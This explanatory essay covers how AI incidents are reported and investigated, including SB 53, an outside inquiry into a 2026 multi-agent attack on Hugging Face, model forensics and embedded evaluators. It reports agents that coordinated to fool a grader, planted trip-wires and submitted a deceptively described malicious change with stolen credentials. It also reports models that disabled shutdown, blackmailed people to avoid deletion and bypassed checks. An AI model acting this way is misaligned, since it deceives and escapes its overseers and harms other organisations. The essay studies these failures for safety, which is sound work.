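California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with developers' assessments of risks from internal use and reports from employees. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

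Other developers aren't on that list. The state could publish a general warning in its annual summary, but the summary must be anonymized and may come many months later. In 1974, TWA's pilots didn't know about United's near miss, although the FAA did. SB 53 could likewise leave developers unaware of failures the state knows about, unless the Office of Emergency Services finds a way to send prompt warnings that don't disclose the report itself.

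The exemption stops a journalist from requesting a report, but it doesn't by itself stop the attorney general from using the report to seek a penalty. A developer therefore reports to people who can punish it, while the public sees almost nothing. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator never learns who filed a report, and anyone can read many of the reports.

The public has good reasons to want more disclosure. Customers may be relying on the model that failed, and voters can't judge a regulator if they don't know what it was told. Secrecy can also protect the regulator. Around the time Bond tried to end the waiver, an aviation magazine wrote that the FAA was angry about a NASA study that contradicted its projections of near collisions. If the FAA had controlled the reports, that study might never have appeared.

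Removing names from reports won't work as well for AI as it does for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. There are only a few frontier developers, and readers would quickly recognize OpenAI from a description of 1,200 agents coordinating through a package store. A reporting system for AI incidents can realistically hide which employee reported an event, but often not which company it happened to.

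A reasonable rule would keep employees' names confidential permanently and treat companies differently depending on the harm. If a near miss stayed within the developer, the receiving body could withhold the company's name and send the technical lesson to other developers immediately. If an incident reached another organization's systems, the company's name and the main facts should become public once the victims know and the urgent flaws have been fixed. Aviation sets the precedent by excluding accidents from confidentiality. Developers would dislike being named, but outsiders often expose such incidents anyway.

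### Employees as a separate channel

A company's report reflects what its managers know and are willing to say. Employees may know about failures that managers never heard about or decided not to report. SB 53 gives employees who report failures some legal protection.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. These rules are part of California's labor code and don't apply to people employed under the law of another state or country.

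Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a person at the company with authority over them, or an authorized investigator. Companies must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Directors and officers receive quarterly summaries of the reports and the company's response, unless the employee has accused them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees.

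Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits California's AI law for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. Critics object to what legislators removed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, one amendment excluded contractors. This gap is significant because outside firms build some of the tests in which AI agents have escaped.

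SB 53 protects people who report an impending disaster much better than people who report something odd. Suppose an engineer who maintained Artifactory had found the agents' message board in May 2026 and wanted to tell the state. Using a package store as a message board didn't violate SB 53, so the engineer would have needed to be a covered employee to be protected. The engineer may not have been one, since that depends on whether maintaining a package store counts as managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

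A NASA-style body for AI could accept those reports. It would need technical staff and would have no power to punish, and it could remove names before passing reports on. Its main difficulty would be protecting the identity of people who report from small teams. If only six people knew about a message board, their employer could guess who had reported it. The body could wait until several reports described similar behavior or combine them into one warning, though there might not be time for that if the hazard were urgent.

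### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

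Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July 2026 incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

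The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and the two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a confidentiality policy while doing safety work, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up regardless of who is right. The three wrote that they feared communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. Colleagues who know only that someone lost a job over messages to an outside investigator have reason to say less to the next investigator. Aviation had a similar experience in 1979, when the head of the largest pilots' union told members that the FAA could use their reports to build cases. Bond's plan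 would have kept reporters anonymous, but the misunderstanding persisted at a congressional hearing weeks later.

SB 53 probably would not have covered these conversations. METR is a private nonprofit, so it would have to count as an authorized investigator, and none of the three has publicly described the messages as reporting a legal violation or a catastrophic risk. Korbak describes ordinary work with an investigator his employer had invited, which whistleblower law isn't really designed for.

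A written agreement between the company and outside investigators, made before the inquiry begins, would be a better fit. It could specify which employees may speak to the investigators, what they may share without asking, and who decides in doubtful cases. The company would promise not to discipline anyone for a good-faith disclosure within those limits, and an employee accused of exceeding them could ask someone outside the management chain to review the case.

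## Who should investigate, and what access do they need?

An agreement about which employees may talk to outside investigators is useful only if someone lets investigators in. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI itself decided whether to let investigators in and which questions they could answer. It could also remove non-public information from what they published.

An incident report is the company's own account. An investigator checks it against evidence the company didn't select, and may ask about decisions the company would rather not discuss.

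The developer has nearly all of that evidence, including the transcripts, the model, the training data and the staff who made the decisions. It also has a stake in the answer. If an agent broke into another company because someone misconfigured a network, the developer can fix the network and carry on, whereas it may have to delay or retrain an expensive model if training taught the agent to cheat. When Anthropic first explained the break-ins by its own agents, it leaned toward the cause that was less expensive to fix, and it withdrew that explanation two months later. Its staff may have been sincere, but nobody outside the company could check the explanation when Anthropic published it.

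### The outside inquiry into the July 2026 incident

METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI agreed on an investigation on July 29, eight days after OpenAI announced its involvement. Wijk and colleagues were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later.

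The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the early data had gaps. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

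To test how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Any investigator who depends on a developer for data could copy this check, but it can't detect agents that never posted on the board.

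OpenAI's first announcement explained the attack as a search for test answers. Wijk and colleagues found a much larger project to fool the grader and described how the agents organized it. One agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Some agents set "trip-wires" that would send information about the grader back to the board after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running.

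These findings change what a developer should fix. A developer that knew only the first explanation might hide its test answers better. With the fuller account, it would also have reasons to stop agents from communicating and to remove impossible tasks.

The investigators could not establish how the attack would have ended. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. By early that morning, all 11 agents identified as the main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the runs, but they don't know which one or why. The attack may therefore have faded partly by accident, before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

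#### Reading the transcripts with a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing for free, or about $300 per transcript.

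One example shows the risk of relying on AI models to investigate incidents. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol summarized the episode without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the same behavior, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, noting that other agents had approved the change.

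Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either copy had misled them on purpose, and they think a human given enough time would have avoided most of the errors they caught. Having a model from another developer read the same transcripts would be a sensible precaution, since two unrelated models are less likely to share a sympathy for the agents under investigation. People could then focus on the transcripts where the models disagreed.

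#### The missing model

The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to prevent another escape, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, in which an investigator changes one part of the situation and sees whether the model still misbehaves. A developer could instead keep a copy on an isolated machine that only investigators may use.

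### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI gave the investigators free computing but did not otherwise pay them. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted. The investigators were free to publish the scope and terms of their work, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Critics who discussed the report online replied that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information and could choose not to invite the investigators back. The critics thought OpenAI had gained publicity for allowing outside scrutiny while accepting little of it.

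Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to weigh the harshness of a report against the chance of future invitations.

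OpenAI controlled which subjects the findings could cover. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and repairs. But OpenAI is unlikely to have dictated the findings themselves, since several embarrassed it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than the one made online.

METR also had a small stake of its own. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published a summary on June 26, according to its list of publications. If METR investigated whether tests before release should have caught that the model would join such an attack, it would be reviewing its own work.

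### METR's proposal for a full investigation

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as opposed to the ability to do so. METR wants developers to log misalignment incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, and it wants independent researchers to lead the investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the questions and the access METR asked for. The table matches the questions to the access and to what happened at OpenAI.

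| Question | Access that would help answer it | In the OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Interviews with staff; complete transcripts | Answered, with some details of training redacted |
| How did the agents' reasoning change? Did they deceive people or work together? | Complete transcripts, including chain of thought | Preliminary answers |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Ability to run the models in similar situations | Out of scope |
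| Did the behavior belong to a wider pattern? | Transcripts from other runs; automated searches of training data | Out of scope |
| Which part of training produced it? | Automated searches of training data; ablation tests | Out of scope |
| Would the planned fixes remove the cause? | All of the above, plus the repaired model | Out of scope |

In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data and train the model again to see whether the behavior disappears. This is the most direct and most expensive way to test a suspected cause in training. For a frontier model, an investigator would probably have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, and the result might not apply to the original.

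METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry resembles this narrower first stage. Its findings are most useful for learning what happened and least useful for deciding whether the next model is safe to train, because that decision depends on the last three questions in the table.

Other developers need those answers too, because they may be producing the same behavior in their own models if it came from a common training method. They can worry less if it came from a feature specific to OpenAI's training.

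### Telling misalignment from a mistake

Investigators can't tell an agent's motive from its action alone. An agent that deletes the code monitoring it may have been trying to make a program run faster, in which case a filter that asks a person to approve deletions would be enough. If the agent wanted to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, calls the work of telling misalignment apart from mistakes "model forensics". It classes a harmful action as misalignment if the AI system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm.

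The post lists ten alarming behaviors that had more ordinary explanations. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after instructions to allow it. The behavior looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared once researchers told the models that the shutdown instruction took priority over the math. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The rate fell from 86% of runs to 18% after researchers removed a sentence telling it to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A rate of 18% is still troubling, so even when an ordinary explanation accounts for most of a behavior, the rest may need its own explanation.

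#### An experiment on a lazy model

The post also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic check for a certain kind of error to a code library, add a small file, and save its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after writing that the repairs would be a lot of work.

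The researchers first tested whether Kimi was cheating deliberately. If it was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and its cheating rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

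They then tested whether Kimi was knowingly acting against the developer by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it were trying to hide its cheating, it should have picked the narrower review more often after cheating than after fixing every error. They saw no such pattern, and concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

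This conclusion is weaker than the first one. The post acknowledges that Kimi may have recognized the choice of review as a test, or misunderstood it. People also cut corners openly when they know their boss would object, so acting openly doesn't show that the model thought its action was allowed.

#### Applying the method to agents that attack

The evidence of misalignment is stronger for OpenAI's agents, because some of them wrote, before attacking Hugging Face, that they had no authorization to do so. We still don't know why that knowledge didn't stop them. An investigator could restart an agent from the moment it found the message board and change one thing at a time, such as replacing its impossible task with a solvable one or removing the assignments from other agents. If agents with solvable tasks stayed out of the attack, repairing the test would be a large part of the fix. If they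 still joined, the investigator would look more closely at training.

Such experiments require the original model, the transcript, a snapshot of the agent's files and a substitute for any outside service the agent used. Another AI model might have to simulate that service. Nobody could faithfully replay 1,200 agents answering each other over several days, but replaying one agent's decision against a frozen copy of the board may be feasible. Anthropic did something similar when it reran Mythos 5 with altered evidence.

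Model forensics also depends on a readable chain of thought, because investigators usually get their first ideas about a motive from it. A capable model that wanted to do harm would probably choose occasions when it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake. According to the post, the method should work on powerful systems but not on superintelligent ones.

Investigators may prefer one explanation of an incident over another. A developer saves money if the incident is judged a mistake rather than misalignment. The post describes building a case strong enough to justify an expensive response as a particularly important use of forensics, and someone with that aim could be too quick to find misalignment. Both could reduce this bias by publishing, before an experiment, which result would count against their preferred explanation.

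### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behavior, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Like METR, it thinks that testing a model just before its release comes too late for failures like the July 2026 incident. Risk also depends on a company's monitoring and response to warnings, which a tester can't see by questioning a model.

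Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so the company lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

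A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ, so calling them all "embedded" leaves out important details.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
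| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether a redaction was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |
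| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The limits in the last row would have seriously weakened a report on the July 2026 incident. Under Transluce's terms, the investigators could have published findings about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the internal model that caused most of the damage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states this limit and adds that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above management will at least see them.

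The rule on employees would matter most for decisions that left few written records. Suppose an on-call engineer told Apollo why the run of June 27 had continued. Apollo could publish the explanation only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence established it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that outsiders have the fewest other ways to get.

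Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's part, which will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contract work. METR's part is closer to its July proposal. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will be able to test versions of the model saved during training. These tests could show how a bad tendency develops, though in a different run from the one that produced the July model.

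#### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies apart from computing resources, but Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

Refusing payment doesn't remove every tie. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify an accountant with comparable ties from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job, but his most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

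That objection applies to all of these arrangements, including those with evaluators who have no friends at the company. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic could remove METR's team. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

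Embedded evaluators could help an investigation a great deal, because they would already know the systems and could make sure that nobody deleted the model or its logs. But they should not lead it, since part of the investigation would be finding out why they hadn't noticed the problem earlier. METR, for example, has tested the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses in each. If an agent later escaped through a weakness that METR had missed, someone outside METR should write the report.

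### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR was also preparing an independent review of Anthropic's break-ins in August, and Anthropic discussed it in September. METR's list of publications up to November 5 contains no report on those incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so the absence is weak evidence that the review was unfinished. The list does include two other METR reviews, which cover the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

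The clearest public evidence of how METR's access to Anthropic works in practice comes from another project, which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

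A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full version. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing material could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He argued that information worth keeping from the public could still be shared with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

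Byrne has the better argument if the committee can keep the material secure. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in hiding its training methods from competitors, but that is no reason for METR to be the only outside body to see the evidence. The same dispute would arise over an incident report, where the redacted evidence might concern a danger to other companies' systems.

### Boards, regulators and national institutes

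Critics most often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. It investigates aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can demand records and testimony, but it can't write safety rules or fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers join its investigations as "parties" and supply technical experts. The board leads, keeps the parties' lawyers and insurers out, and writes its own analysis. American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts.

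This arrangement deals with several problems in the OpenAI inquiry. Investigators would use the developer's knowledge without needing its permission, and they wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

Investigators should also be separate from the regulator. In its report on TWA flight 514, the NTSB concluded that the crew had descended early because air traffic control procedures were unclear. The FAA was responsible for those procedures, so it would have been judging its own work if it had led the investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services would face a similar conflict if it had to investigate whether it had read SB 53's reporting threshold too narrowly.

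A regulator or attorney general has the advantage of existing legal powers. But these officials mainly ask whether a company broke the law, and under SB 53 a developer can have a very informative failure without breaking it.

A national AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, has technical staff and public funding. But it has generally worked with companies by agreement, so a developer it criticized could become less cooperative. It may also have a conflict of interest, as the UK institute would if it investigated the incident during its own test of Mythos 5.

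| Who investigates | Can it compel evidence? | Who controls publication? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Yes, if a law gives it the power | The board | Needs a new law and scarce specialists |
| Regulator or attorney general | Yes, within its legal powers | The agency or a court | Looks for violations, so staff are less candid |
| National AI institute | Usually not | The institute, within its agreements with companies | Depends on the companies' cooperation |
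| Embedded evaluator | No | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions | The company can end the arrangement |

An independent board is the best choice to investigate the few most serious incidents, such as an agent breaking into another organization. The board would need legal power to make the developer preserve the model, and to run the model in isolation on the developer's premises so that trade secrets could stay there. It should decide what to redact after hearing the developer's objections. The developer could investigate lesser incidents, with an embedded evaluator checking the work.

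Such a board would be hard to staff because the people who can trace an agent's behavior back to its training mostly work for frontier developers or for a few nonprofits that depend on those developers for access. One of those nonprofits, METR, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, partly to investigate incidents. A new agency would have to compete for staff with organizations funded on that scale or borrow specialists case by case, and keep them off cases involving companies they had recently worked with.

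An AI board would also need to work faster than the NTSB, which usually publishes basic facts within about a month but often takes more than a year to determine the cause. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a late finding can still save lives. A frontier developer may already be training its next model under the same conditions. The board would therefore have to send developers interim warnings about suspected causes and accept that some will be wrong.

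## What can be learned if the first significant failure is a catastrophe?

Investigating a failure helps only if someone is left to apply the findings. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but left regulators, utilities and engineers in place to reform the industry. A bad enough AI failure might not leave the people and institutions needed to make such reforms.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster, such as a conventional world war, but a "terminal" one kills its victims or cripples them permanently. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that trial and error can't work for such risks because nobody would be able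 to learn from the error. People developed their habits for handling danger through repeated wars, epidemics and accidents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit he co-founded that wants to halt frontier AI development. *AGI Ruin* argues that developers can learn much from weak systems, whose failures do limited harm, but that at some level of ability, a system that worked against people could kill all of them. Its developers would therefore have to get it right on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle, and he expects that researchers with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

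Nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. People disagree about whether lessons from smaller failures would still apply to a system capable of causing such a disaster. If they do, having only one chance to prevent it matters much less.

### What has to survive

Institutions would still be able to learn from some catastrophes. If an AI agent cut off a region's electricity for weeks and thousands of people died, governments, courts and engineers would still exist and could preserve the evidence, investigate and change the rules.

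After an existential catastrophe, nobody could apply lessons from the failure. Humanity might be extinct, or people might survive but permanently lose the power to correct AI systems.

A catastrophe could also leave survivors less able to respond. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) considers a severe pandemic that someone creates with AI's help. Governments could be busy managing the pandemic while AI development continued at nearly the same pace, and they might miss the chance to act on the lesson.

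A failure can also destroy the means of correcting it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander with software that engineers could repair by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at its relay, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

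An AI developer's equivalents of that antenna are the logs, the monitors and the ability to stop a run. If an agent's first harmful act disabled all three, it might do little damage itself and still leave nobody able to respond to later harmful acts.

### When should a warning come first?

Suppose that catastrophes occur at an average rate of *c* per year and near misses at *n* per year. Both rates are constant, the events are independent, and someone notices each near miss with probability *d*. Noticed near misses then occur at a rate of *dn*. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any noticed warning is its share of the combined rate:

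c / (c + dn)

With nine near misses for every catastrophe, the first failure people notice has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe if they notice every near miss, and about a 36% chance if they notice one in five.

| Near misses per catastrophe | People notice all | Half | One in five | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |

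One in five isn't an especially pessimistic figure. A 2007 review of records at an English hospital found that its reporting system had captured about 17% of incidents. Anthropic noticed none of its four break-ins when they happened.

A warning also has to leave time to act. Suppose that catastrophes occur once in 20 years on average, near misses occur nine times as often, and people notice every near miss but need two years to change anything. The chance that the first event is a catastrophe is 10%. If the first event is a near miss, there is still about a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the two years before anything changes. The delay therefore raises the total chance that a catastrophe comes before any change from 10% to about 19%.

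In practice, the rates change as models become more capable. If early models can cause near misses but not catastrophes, people have a period in which to notice warnings before a catastrophe becomes possible. Suppose that near misses occur three times a year on average during that period and people notice one in five. They have about a 70% chance of noticing at least one if the period lasts two years, but only about a 10% chance if it lasts two months.

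Systems that hide their failures lower *d*, and probably lower it most for the models best able to cause a catastrophe. If those models are also the best at hiding near misses, people will mostly see the failures of less capable models. The events are then no longer independent, and the formula will be too optimistic.

A system that planned ahead might avoid near misses altogether, since a failed attempt could get it shut down or retrained. Or it might make an attempt early, despite poor odds, because it expected its developer to replace it with a model that had different goals. The early attempt would give people a warning. Participants raised both possibilities in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI.

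Good safeguards can also reduce the number of visible warnings. If a sandbox stops every small escape, the first failure the public sees may come from a much more capable model. This is a strong reason to record and report the escapes it stopped, though not to weaken the sandbox.

### How little a clean record proves

If a model completes *N* comparable runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, the upper limit with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N, and setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

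A thousand runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that performed a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 of them. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, a developer would need about three million comparable runs without a failure.

From 1969 until the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants ran for nearly 400 reactor-years without severe core damage. That record put an upper limit of about 1 in 130 on the yearly chance of such damage at each reactor. The government's estimate of 1 in 20,000 and the much higher estimate based on precursors were both below that limit, so the record couldn't show which was more accurate.

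Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious as its four break-ins, but this is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests. If the search would have caught every such case, the upper limit on the rate of other serious cases is about 1 in 160 million. If it would have caught only one in five, the limit is about 1 in 32 million. The total should also exclude runs without internet access, which would raise the limit further.

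Runs of an old model also aren't fully comparable with runs of a new one. *Irretrievability* illustrates this kind of gap with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce 11 months without gravity. Any failure rate it calculated from tests on Earth would have left out this danger.

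Trials of the previous model are still useful evidence about a new one. The two usually share much of their training method, so they will probably share some faults and strengths. But a developer can't add the old model's clean runs to the new model's and apply the 3/*N* rule to the total.

#### Disasters that nobody could record

A further problem is that people will never find, in their own past, a disaster that killed all possible observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that they may therefore underestimate how often such disasters happen, much as someone who surveyed only old soldiers would underestimate the danger of war.

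Suppose that a type of disaster strikes with probability *P* and leaves no observers with probability *Q*. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the share with such a disaster is:

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If *P* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, that share is only about 1.1%. Surviving observers who took it as the true chance would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine. The error grows as the disaster becomes more lethal.

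In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this effect biases estimates of risk. One reason to doubt the bias is that humanity would probably not have survived if lethal disasters were frequent, so its survival suggests a lower rate.

The dispute matters more for asteroids, which have a long history, than for AI. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, so the fact that none has killed everyone would be weak evidence of their safety even without a selection effect. A smaller version of the effect is more relevant to developers. Their incident records won't include a failure if an agent erases all evidence of it.

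### Will smaller failures come first?

An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* argued that the first failure is very unlikely to be the fatal one. Developers release a series of models and gradually give them longer and more responsible work. A catastrophe could come without warning only if every earlier model had hidden its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher instead expects increasingly large failures. People might explain these away, but then they would have had many chances and missed them all.

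The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction well. They escalated from agents cheating on their own tasks, as in much of METR's catalog, to the coordinated attack on Hugging Face. People eventually noticed them, and nobody died.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers learn from early failures but doubt that the lessons will be enough. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, separates the time before AI systems could kill everyone from the time after. It compares testing an AI in the earlier period to making a colleague named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse his power as dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

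The researcher replied that in reality there would be many Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town, and later ones might run a province and then a country. It would be strange if all of them behaved perfectly until one ruled the world.

Other participants answered that the final step would still be new, however many steps came before it. They argued that a system that can't win has a reason to behave, and that it loses this reason once it can win. They also pointed out that methods that work on small models sometimes fail on larger ones. The researcher agreed that things can get worse with scale but expected people to see it happening.

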